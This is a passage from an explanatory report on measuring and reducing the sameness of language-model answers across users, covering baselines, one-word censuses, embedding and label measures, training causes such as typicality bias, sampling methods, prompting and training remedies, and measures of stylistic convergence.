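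Resampling one request still shows what people would receive if they all typed the same words into a model that knew nothing about them. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) use it this way in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, to approximate many users sending the same prompt. A model that answers "river" 90% of the time therefore produces sameness across anonymous users.

Resampling covers only the empty user context, though, so it doesn't measure how answers depend on the user. Nor does it give a safe upper or lower limit on the variety that real users see, because context can make answers more or less varied. In the test with real accounts, Tesla came up much less often than it did without memory, while adding "I love music" to a question about albums concentrated the answers on one record.

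A score pooled across several models describes what AI users as a whole might read, but it overstates the variety among users of any one chatbot. For the time metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues found an average cosine distance of 0.144 within a model and 0.301 in the pool of all 15, so about half of the pooled variety came from differences between models.

### Why idea labels and embeddings disagree

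Cosine similarity is only a moderate guide to whether two answers share an idea. In the labelled data from Schaeffer and colleagues, a randomly chosen pair of answers with the same idea had a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Embeddings reflect length, format and phrasing as well as content. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), an embedding measure applied to free-form answers ranked the Chinese model Ernie 4.5 as the clearest outlier in content, but inspection showed that the difference came from its wordiness and formatting. When Ernie had to answer in one word, its choices were more conventional than those of most other models.

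An average similarity score also doesn't show how the answers are distributed. A score of 0.8 could come from a hundred mild rewordings of one metaphor, or from a set with one dominant metaphor and a few very different ones. The difference matters to a tester who wants more variety, because in the second case the model already offers alternatives.

Different measures of the same embeddings can give opposite rankings. Time was the least diverse of the twelve topics when measured by average similarity within a model, but among the most diverse when measured by the number of independent directions in which the answers varied. This happened because the small differences among the river metaphors pointed in many directions. Three clustering programs also disagreed, finding 31, 14 and 11 groups in the same 750 answers.

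Labels avoid some of these problems because they record the idea directly, but the results depend on how broad the labels are. Measured sameness rises if "ocean" and "tide" count as kinds of river, and falls if a river that carries people away counts as a different idea from a river that wears down stone. The tester should choose the labels before comparing groups of users and apply the same ones to every group.

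Labels also need checking. Schaeffer and colleagues had another copy of Claude Fable 5 label 100 answers from each collection without seeing the earlier labels. The two copies agreed on all 100 of the new answers and 98 of the original ones about whether a river was present. The labels are therefore consistent, but two copies of one model could make the same mistake. Having people check a sample would guard against that.

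Finally, a report should give the share of the most common answer alongside the effective number. Two equally common images give an effective number of 2, but one image that accounts for most answers, with the rest spread across rare images, can give nearly the same figure, as with the 1.86 for single metaphors.

### The One-Word Census

Asking for a single word is the simplest way to avoid arguments about similarity. Parikh sent 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", to 105 models, eight times each. The models came from more than 20 developers and had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a company can add to every chat). Two answers counted as the same only if the words matched after minor tidying, such as merging plurals.

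A single answer made up at least 80% of responses in 28 of the 96 categories. Oak was 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer was 95% of the answers for tools. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of responses. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are, given the answers of all the others:

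surprisal = −log₂ [(times other models gave this answer + 1) / (all answers by other models + number of different answers)]

If the other 104 models give 832 answers, 790 of them "oak", and there are 11 different trees in all, an answer of "oak" scores 0.09 bits, and a tree that no other model gave scores 9.7. Averaged over all categories, Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional model (1.00 bits), and Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, was the least (5.30 bits). A high score can come from mistakes as well as originality, since some of Phi-4's unusual answers were wrong, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

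When given the same request eight times, Claude Opus 4.5 produced about 1.2 different words on average, and Phi-4 about five. These figures measure variation within each model, so they are more relevant than the pooled shares for people who use a single chatbot anonymously.

Parikh checked whether the one-word rule caused the sameness. Without the rule, the models still chose oak 95% of the time. The rule did change some answers that were names. The painter the models named most often was Picasso with the rule and Vincent van Gogh without it.

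The popular answers aren't simply the most common English words either. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If models had picked from the same set of answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text, the top answer would have made up 12% of answers on average instead of 63%.

For a human baseline, Parikh used a 2004 study in which American students listed examples of various categories. On average, the top answer in a category made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the students' first responses. The models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories the studies shared. Only 31% of the students named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the students, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers.

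This comparison counts each model eight times and each student once. Parikh therefore repeated it with one vote per model, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The gap remained, with an effective number of answers of 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students.

These results are the best evidence here that models are narrower than people, though only for one-word choices. The students were also a narrow population, and they listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave only one. Wording can matter too. Diamond made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone", but 88% when the prompt asked for "a precious stone", the wording used with the students.

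### Comparing 27 models with a web search

We can learn little from one word about the information people get from longer answers. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of factual claims instead in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 wordings from a collection of prompt templates, such as "write me an essay about" the topic. They tested each model with and without *retrieval*, which supplies passages from web pages along with the prompt.

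The researchers collected 1.7 million answers and used a language model to split them into about 70 million claims. Another program put two claims in the same group if each implied the other. The researchers then computed the effective number of claims for each model and topic.

A fair comparison also has to allow for claims that a sample hasn't yet turned up. If one source has few claims to offer and another has many, an equal-sized sample will capture most of the first source's range but miss much of the second's. To correct for this, Wright and colleagues estimate *coverage*, the share of a source's output that belongs to groups already seen. If a sample has n claims, f₁ groups that occur once and f₂ groups that occur twice, then

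coverage = 1 − (f₁ / n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

If a sample of 100 claims has 20 groups that appear once and 10 that appear twice, its coverage is 0.80, so a new claim has about a 20% chance of belonging to a group the sample lacks. The researchers shrank the samples from the different models until their coverage matched.

Their baseline was the text of up to 40 pages from a Google search for each topic. The search results had an effective number of 3,110 claims on average, 18.7% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The true gap is probably larger, because the search samples had lower coverage than the model samples and the researchers couldn't fully correct for that.

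The percentage gap also depends on the baseline. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information than Google. But with Google as the baseline, the difference is 489 out of 3,110, or 15.7%.

Retrieval made the models' claims considerably more varied. In a mixed-effects model, answers from memory had an effective number of about 940 claims, and retrieval added about 657. The increase was larger for some countries' topics than for others, and largest where the search results themselves were varied. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones.

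Wright and colleagues found that variety had generally increased in newer models, except in the Qwen family. In Parikh's census, one-word answers became more conventional over successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen. These findings can both be true, because a model can include more facts in its essays while becoming more predictable when asked to name a tree. The two studies also cover different models, and Parikh found no clear trend across all the major developers after separating small models from large ones.

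Using 200 wordings makes this study's data more like answers to a population of users than repeated sampling of one prompt would. But the study didn't vary what the model knew about the user. Its 1.7 million answers also come to about one per wording for each model, topic and setting, so the study can't separate the effect of wording from chance.

Web search is a sensible baseline for people who would otherwise have read web pages, but few people would have read 40 of them. The measure also counts different claims whether or not they are true. A model could score higher on variety by making more mistakes, so a tester should check accuracy too.

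### Choosing a baseline

Each baseline answers a different question:

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | Are these answers about the same thing? | Almost any relevant answers pass |
| Different ideas, same request | Are the answers more alike than the request alone would make them? | Includes any style the models share |
| Human answers | Do models narrow what people would have written? | Depends on which people, and some may use AI |
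| Web search | Do users see less than they would by searching? | Few people read many pages |
| Base model | Did post-training reduce variety? | Some of the base model's variety is failure to answer |
| List of valid answers | How much of what is possible do users see? | Depends on how complete and how long the list is |

In the census, Parikh also tested the stages of Olmo 3.1, a later version of the open model family mentioned earlier. The base model gave the other models' favourite answer 23% of the time, and the finished version gave it 57% of the time. But a base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so some of its replies differ only because they don't address the question. When Parikh instead compared the probabilities the base model assigned to a handful of popular answers, the favourite already ranked first in 68% of categories. The sampled answers therefore exaggerated how much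 post-training had changed the model's preferences.

Comparing a model's answers with a long list of valid ones can make the model look very narrow. Kirsten and colleagues asked models 100 times to write about a famous physicist, and the models named only about 6% of the physicists on the matching Wikipedia list. That figure is low partly because the list has several hundred names, and a hundred texts about one physicist each can't cover them all. But the same few people kept appearing, most often Einstein, and that finding doesn't depend on the list's length.

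The researchers also compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave when repeatedly asked for someone new. In ten ordinary tries, models gave between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average. Repeated requests produced more, which suggests that the models could have named other physicists in the ordinary tries but didn't. This baseline also needs to be checked for errors, because some models began to give invalid names, which made up 71% of the total for Qwen 2.5.

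For a crossed test, the most practical baseline is the average similarity between answers that give different ideas for the same request, since the tester can compute it from answers already collected. Suppose the average similarity between different users' answers is 0.83. If answers with different ideas average 0.80, then 0.83 is little reason for concern. If they average 0.50, most users are probably getting the same idea, and counting the labels would confirm it.

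A baseline alone does not determine how much sameness is acceptable. Kirsten and colleagues point out that a standard answer is often what people need, and that narrowness matters more when they are learning, exploring or comparing options. For example, one famous proof is enough for a student who wants to know whether there are infinitely many primes, but a student learning to write proofs would benefit from seeing several.

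The human baseline is also not always a good target. When Parikh's comparison group of American students had to name a country, 66% named the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their other choices over Japan, France, Canada and others. A chatbot that matched the students would have answered more like a human, but it would usually have named the United States, where most of the world's users don't live.

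## Finding the source of sameness across users and widening the answers

A baseline can show that too many users get the same answer, but not why. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces one habit shared by the company's models to a single training reward.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked that the check include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

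The cause began to emerge with GPT-5.4, when mentions rose again and OpenAI split its traffic by a user setting. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" came with a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives

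Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" per response as other responses did. If the word had simply become popular online, it would have appeared more evenly across responses.

This split wasn't a crossed test. People who choose a nerdy personality may ask more about fantasy games, which would bring up goblins under any setting. OpenAI avoided this problem by comparing training outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

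That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions came from users who hadn't chosen it. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. All users share one model, so a habit rewarded under one setting can spread to the others. Reusing the model's goblin answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning can strengthen the habit further, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many such answers.

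The goblins depended heavily on a user setting, so they were audience-shaped, but they were also becoming a shared habit. Anyone who tracked only the ratio between the two groups would have missed the spread, because the ratio stays at 78 when both rates double.

### Why the instruction wasn't a cure

OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and other creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the company added an instruction, quoted by Mother Jones, to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

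An instruction like this changes the model's input but not the model itself. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction, for Codex users who want the goblins back. To address the cause, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. Its account gives no figures for a model trained after those changes, so we know more about the cause than about how well the fix worked.

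### Tracing a lighthouse keeper

Outsiders can't inspect a company's rewards or traffic, but they can search the training data of an open model. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* did this for the recurring lighthouse keeper mentioned earlier. The researchers used five simple requests, such as "Tell me a story," to collect 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, which develops Olmo. At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%.

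They then looked for the same words in places the models might have learned them. The counts for "Elias" were:

| Text | Uses per million words |
|---|---|
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data | 52.7 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 |
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 |

Novels and web text cannot explain the name's frequency. Even in post-training, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in reinforcement learning, which suggests the later stages contributed more than their size would imply. The researchers speculate that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many other stories, so the lighthouse remains as a safe choice.

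This is weaker evidence than OpenAI had, because it shows where the words occur but not which examples changed the model. To confirm the cause, someone would have to retrain Olmo without those 3,053 stories and see whether Elias still appeared.

Comparing models from different developers is another way to separate the effects of web data from those of post-training. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared how often models use the em dash and found large differences between models trained on similar web text. Llama models didn't use it at all. The study concludes that the habit may begin in the training text, but that post-training determines its strength. Developers also differ in their system prompts and ways of splitting text into tokens, so some of the difference attributed to post-training may come from these.

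### Possible causes and their tests

| Possible cause | How it narrows the answers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer typical text | Training rewards answers that were already likely | See which of two equally good answers raters choose |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates a narrow set of examples | Compare the model before and after this stage |
| Preference optimisation | Probability moves towards the answers raters like best | Compare the model before and after this stage |
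| Chat template | The markers around each message trigger a standard style | Send the same request without the markers |
| Sampling rule | Software discards less likely tokens | Sample with no tokens discarded |

*Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, attributes much of the sameness across users to human raters. People tend to like familiar text, so they favour the more typical of two equally good answers. The paper calls this *typicality bias* and reports finding it in human preference datasets.

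A little algebra shows how the bias narrows a model. Preference training usually rewards answers that people like and penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the resulting probabilities as

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where p₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose several answers are equally good, but raters add a bonus of α log p₀(y) for typical text. Then

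p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

If the starting model compares time to a river in 50% of answers, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 20%, and α is twice β, the exponent is 3. The river's share rises to 78%, while the thief's falls to 17% and the weaver's to 5%. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the extra raters share the same taste.

Chat templates are easier to test because the model stays the same. A template consists of hidden markers that show where each message begins and ends. *The Price of Format* (2025) compared structured templates with plain instructions and found that the templates significantly reduced variety in meaning and topic.

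### Where Olmo loses its variety

Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of variety at each stage of Olmo 3's post-training, using the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. Preference optimisation here means *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The changes are percentages of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
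|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | | | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three training stages, so the method alone can't explain why they lost variety at different points. Their fine-tuning data differed, with Think's coming from only two teacher models and Instruct's from a broader mix. Instruct also started fine-tuning from the already narrowed Think model and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety, so further training can partly reverse the narrowing.

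RL-Zero's stories beat the base model's only about half the time, whereas those from Think and Instruct won more than 97% of comparisons, so the 93% for RL-Zero isn't a reason to skip the other stages. Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming tasks.

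Instruction tuning can reduce variety more in larger models. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories, and used a judge model to label features such as the setting and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. When the researchers trained their own models, adding more fine-tuning examples also reduced variety. They suggest that a larger model, or one trained on more examples, fits the fine-tuning data more closely and so picks up its narrow range of topics.

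### Good answers that sampling can't reach

A narrowed model usually still gives other good answers some probability. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates why those answers rarely appear. In one of its examples, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

They identify two problems in the probabilities. In *order miscalibration*, some good next tokens rank below bad ones, so any cutoff either excludes good tokens or includes bad ones. In *shape miscalibration*, a few good tokens have most of the probability, while the other good tokens are mixed with bad ones in a long tail.

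To measure the first problem, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a judge model to mark which tokens led to sensible text. They allowed only those tokens for the first two steps, then let the model continue normally. The average variety in meaning was 0.40. With ordinary cutoffs, each at its best setting that kept at least 80% of answers valid, it was 0.33 for top-k (which keeps the k most likely tokens), 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. Variety was also 0.25 with no cutoff, so top-p didn't cause the narrowness in this test. The results varied by about 0.13 either way, so the ranking of the ordinary cutoffs is uncertain.

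Small losses at each step multiply over a long answer. Assuming that probability falls off geometrically from one rank to the next, Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a model restricted to valid answers satisfies, in the limit,

share of the valid range covered ≤ 1 / 2^m

where m is the number of steps that offer a real choice. With ten such steps, the limit is 1 in 1,024.

The source of sameness varies by task. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, a cutoff based only on the number of valid tokens at each step could produce every state equally often without errors. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, but the usual cutoff rules had cut the list in the wrong place. For random digits, the same cutoff didn't fully solve the problem.

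### Temperature and min-p

An invented example shows why a higher temperature often adds more nonsense than variety. Suppose one good token has a probability of 90%, nine other good tokens have 1% each, and 1,000 bad tokens share the last 1%. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the total:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 90% | 19% |
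| Nine other good tokens | 9% | 18% |
| 1,000 bad tokens | 1% | 63% |

*Min-p* is meant to cut off that tail. It keeps a token only if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the favourite's. With a fraction of 0.1 and a temperature of 2, the threshold in the example is 1.9%. Min-p keeps the nine good alternatives, at 2.0% each, and removes all the bad tokens, after which the nine together have 49% of the probability. But at a temperature of 1, the threshold is 9%, and min-p removes everything except the favourite.

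The example is favourable to min-p because every good token ranks above every bad one. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced the method, reported gains in both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, 2025) reanalysed that paper's human ratings, including the third of the scores that the original analysis had omitted, and found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity. The developers of min-p then ran a second human study with a different task, and Schaeffer's analysis of it found no advantage either.

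### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a remedy of the same name, which changes the request instead of the sampler. The prompt asks for several answers, each with an estimated probability, and software can then pick one at random. If a model has learned to give the most typical answer, it uses a river when asked for a single metaphor. But a typical list of 20 metaphors is varied, so a model asked for a list has to include other ideas.

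Character names give the strongest evidence that this can work. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. In the version based on Verbalized Sampling, the model wrote a story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and a program drew one set. On average, this reduced by 89% the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name.

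The list seems to matter more than the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones when asked for a list and 87% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92% and 94%, respectively.

The stated probabilities also don't predict what the model would choose if asked for one answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the two using travel destinations. A single request for a distribution produced 34 or 35 destinations, with an effective number of about 16 to 19, while repeated requests for one destination kept producing the same few. To find out what users receive, a tester therefore has to sample the answers users would see.

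Asking for a list doesn't reduce sameness by itself. If a thousand users get nearly the same 20 metaphors and all use the top one, they still end up with the same metaphor.

### Rewording the request

A company can also reword the request before it reaches the model. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five variations of requests like "Write a metaphor about time" across 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another asked it to think of the metaphor most models would give and choose something else.

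All five raised the embedding measures of variety. With the poet prompt, the effective number of directions in which the pooled answers varied rose from 44 to 120. But when a model labelled the main idea of each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which wasn't statistically significant. The most common idea fell from 48% of the answers that could be classified to about 35% under the strongest prompts, but this result is uncertain because the share of answers that couldn't be classified roughly doubled.

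Giving each user a different prompt may work better than giving everyone the same request for originality, but the added text has to affect the content. In the earlier experiment by Zhang, Xin and Zhong, outlines made answers more varied and random strings didn't. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports a similar failure with random strings. When Qwen3-8B was asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, it gave 18 different shades. A prompting method that has the model generate a random string first produced 16.

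### When one favourite replaces another

Banning an overused answer can lead a model to overuse another. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave each model a list of its 20 most common character names to avoid. Gemma then used "Hemlock" 44 times. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before, used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times.

A tester who checked only the banned names would report success. Mozo Quesada and colleagues instead computed the chance that two random characters share any name, and split it into old and new favourites. With cᵢ uses of name i among N characters, the chance is

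Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

A name counts as an old favourite if it made up at least 2% of the characters in the model's ordinary stories.

| Method | Shared name, old favourite | Shared name, new favourite | English names found in US records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 7.0% | about 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban on 20 names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Selection with a running count | 0% | 0.4% | 44% |

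The ban still cut total repetition from about 7.3% to 1.6%. Its larger drawback was that many of the new names weren't real.

The last method combines Verbalized Sampling with a program that counts names across stories. It picks the set of names the model rated most probable, excluding any set with a name that has already reached 2% of characters. That rule almost guarantees the 0% for old favourites, so the 0.4% is more informative. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help, and repetition rose in 13 of the 20 models.

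Stories can have more varied names without being more varied overall. The prompts in this experiment gave the model five pictures or words to include in each story. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that when the prompts left these out, stories became more alike regardless of the names, and the share of near-duplicates rose from 38% to 71%.

### New wording for the same task

In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) show that a diversity score can improve while the content stays narrow. They compared model-written maths problems with 1,477 from a school curriculum, and model-written essay feedback with 3,021 comments by experienced teachers. They discarded unusable outputs, since a problem with no solution can look original.

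Changing "Jada has 30 apples" to "Omar has 47 pears" makes a problem look different without changing the maths. Verbalized Sampling and a prompt asking for deliberately different answers both reduced word overlap between problems. To check for this kind of surface change, Tan and colleagues replaced names, labels and numbers with placeholders and measured similarity again. For the leading models, 25% to 51% of the improvement disappeared.

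Even a score that passes this check can mislead. With Verbalized Sampling, Gemini 3.5 Flash's maths problems had an average embedding similarity of 0.475 after masking, almost the same as the curriculum's 0.479. So Tan and colleagues also labelled what students had to do in each problem. In the curriculum, 49% of problems required a calculation. Across the models, the share was 81% with an ordinary request and still 64% with the diversity prompts. Problems in which students had to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations remained very rare.

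A model assigned the labels, and human checkers agreed with them on 88% of a sample of maths problems. That is good enough to detect the difference between 49% and 64%, but not a much smaller one.

### Training for variety

Instead of scoring each answer separately, *Forty Shades of Blue* makes answers to the same request compete for reward. During training, Qwen3-8B answers each request in six numbered roles, such as "You are role 3." If eᵢ is the embedding of answer i, scaled to length 1, the diversity score is

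dᵢ = min over j ≠ i of (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ) / 2

The score depends on the closest of the other five answers. If it were an average over all five, two identical answers could still score well by being far from the other four.

An answer earns the diversity reward only if its quality reaches a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same request. Penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and stray formatting discourage superficial differences.

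After this training, 100 requests for a shade of blue produced 40 different shades, up from 18. The model's average score on general ability tests also rose by 10.3 percentage points. An earlier method, DivPO, trains on pairs in which the preferred answer is good but rare and the rejected one is common. On an embedding measure of variety, the new method scored 0.482 and DivPO scored 0.274. The new method's training reward also relied on embeddings, so the count of shades is more convincing than this score.

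The variety appears only when the request includes a role number. Without one, the model behaves as usual, which is useful for questions with a single right answer. To reduce sameness across users, a company would have to assign the roles at random.

Springer and colleagues try to prevent the loss in the first place. They separate the choice of what to write about, z, from the way the model writes it:

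p(y | x) = Σ over z of R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

During pretraining, each document begins with short labels such as its topic and the people in it, so the model learns a broad range of subjects, R. Post-training changes the writing, Q, but ignores errors in predicting the labels, so it doesn't directly train the model towards a narrower range. When the finished model gets a request, it first writes labels and then an answer that fits them.

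Their best models lost about a sixth as much variety as conventionally fine-tuned ones. On the story test, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed roughly 85% of the gap to its base model. The method needs labelled documents from pretraining onwards, so a company can't simply add it to a finished chatbot.

### Learning from many people's answers

Skobelev and colleagues aim to match the variety of human answers instead of maximizing variety. They divide the chance that two of the model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are too varied.

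On questions from three large surveys, three of the four small models tested began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on real responses, the ratios for all four came close to 1. On a collection of programming solutions, where the ratios were based on partial similarity instead of exact matches, they started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides.

They also prove that ordinary fine-tuning has to correct the variety if it fits the human answers well enough. If C is the chance of a match, p the human distribution and q the model's, then

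|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

KL(p‖q), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the extra surprise from using the model's probabilities to predict human answers. If it is 0.01 when measured with natural logarithms, the two chances can differ by at most 0.1.

This seems to contradict Springer and colleagues' finding that more fine-tuning reduced variety, but the difference probably comes from the training examples. Survey data contain many people's answers to the same question, so a model that fits them well learns the whole spread of answers. The instruction data were narrower than the pretraining data, so fitting them well makes the model's answers less varied.

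Training on human examples doesn't guarantee a good result, though. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on teachers' feedback, only 75% of the models' comments were acceptable, and the models resorted to stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?"

### Whether prompting is enough

Jiang and colleagues concluded from their Artificial Hivemind study that developers need to change how they train models, because the min-p sampler had left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p's failure doesn't show whether changing prompts would work, and that the study didn't test any change to training. They add that min-p probably doesn't increase variety anyway. The dispute matters in practice because a company can change a prompt immediately and cheaply, while retraining is slow and only the developer can do it.

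The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that prompting is enough. The rewordings Schaeffer and colleagues tested didn't significantly increase the number of ideas.

Karouzos and colleagues disagree and conclude that changes after training alone can't solve the problem. Their main evidence is that switching off Think's written reasoning didn't restore variety. This shows that the reasoning format wasn't the cause, but it is weak evidence about prompts that ask for different answers.

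Springer and colleagues tested such prompts by having models brainstorm before writing or produce several stories in one session. Producing several stories made instruction-tuned models more varied, but neither method made them as varied as their base models. That standard may be too demanding, because some of a base model's variety comes from poor or irrelevant answers. Tan and colleagues compared prompting with retraining on the same two small models. Retraining improved the standard diversity scores more, but neither did much to broaden the kinds of maths problem.

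Software outside the model can vary a feature such as a name or a city without retraining, by collecting candidates and drawing one at random. A broader range of ideas is harder to get this way, because the software can only select unusual ideas if the model generates them first. Training on many people's answers to the same request looks more promising for broadening ideas, but the experiments so far used small models, and survey responses are much simpler than stories or lesson plans.

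## Checking whether style follows the user

Name-swap tests keep the user's wording fixed, so they can't show whether a model's writing style changes with the user's. Research on that question has found that chatbots pick up their users' words, by some measures more than people pick up each other's. This seems at first to contradict the findings of sameness. Linguists call it *accommodation* when speakers adjust their language to a partner, and *convergence* when the adjustment makes the two more alike.

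### A measure of convergence

A common measure takes one feature at a time, such as whether a message contains a negation like "not" or "never":

convergence = P(reply has the feature, given that the user's message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

Suppose the user's message contains a negation in 50 of 200 exchanges, and 35 of those 50 replies contain one too. Across all 200 exchanges, 80 replies contain one. Convergence is 35/50 − 80/200, or 0.30. If the model instead put a negation in 80% of its replies whatever the user wrote, convergence would be 40/50 − 160/200 = 0, because subtracting the overall rate removes any habit the model has with everyone.

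Comparing two speakers' scores is riskier, because the measure also depends on how common the feature is. A little algebra turns it into

convergence = P(message lacks it) × [P(reply has it, given that the message has it) − P(reply has it, given that the message lacks it)]

Suppose a negation in one message raises the probability of a negation in the next message by 20 percentage points, whoever is writing. If 30% of users' messages contain one, the model's convergence is (1 − 0.3) × 0.2 = 0.14. If 80% of the model's much longer replies contain one, the users' convergence is (1 − 0.8) × 0.2 = 0.04. The model seems to adapt more than three times as much as its users, although the effect is the same size in both directions.

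### ChatGPT transcripts from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) applied this measure to up to 5,000 WildChat conversations in each of eight languages. The replies come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the results describe chatbots from a few years ago.

Blevins scored two kinds of feature. One was function words, such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions, which people use largely without noticing. The other was the 100 most frequent nouns. In six of the languages, Blevins kept only nouns with a synonym, so that the writer could in principle have chosen another word. The English results, with two collections of human conversations for comparison, were:

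| Who is adapting | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | .068 | .442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | .035 | .141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | .036 | .132 |
| People in technical support chats | .020 to .022 | .103 to .104 |

ChatGPT scored higher than its users in all eight languages. Its average for function words ranged from .048 in Portuguese to .135 in Italian. Blevins concludes that ChatGPT copies its users' style too much, while users treat it much as they would another person.

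Message length probably explains some of the gap between ChatGPT and its users. In the later WildChat conversations studied in *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026), the median user message had 18 tokens and the median reply had 271. A reply that long contains most kinds of function word, which limits how high users can score.

### When topic passes for style

A bigger problem with the noun scores is that the English list includes words tied to the topic, such as "code", "function", "file" and "data". Someone who asks why a function returns the wrong value will get a reply about functions, even from a model that doesn't adapt to the user's style.

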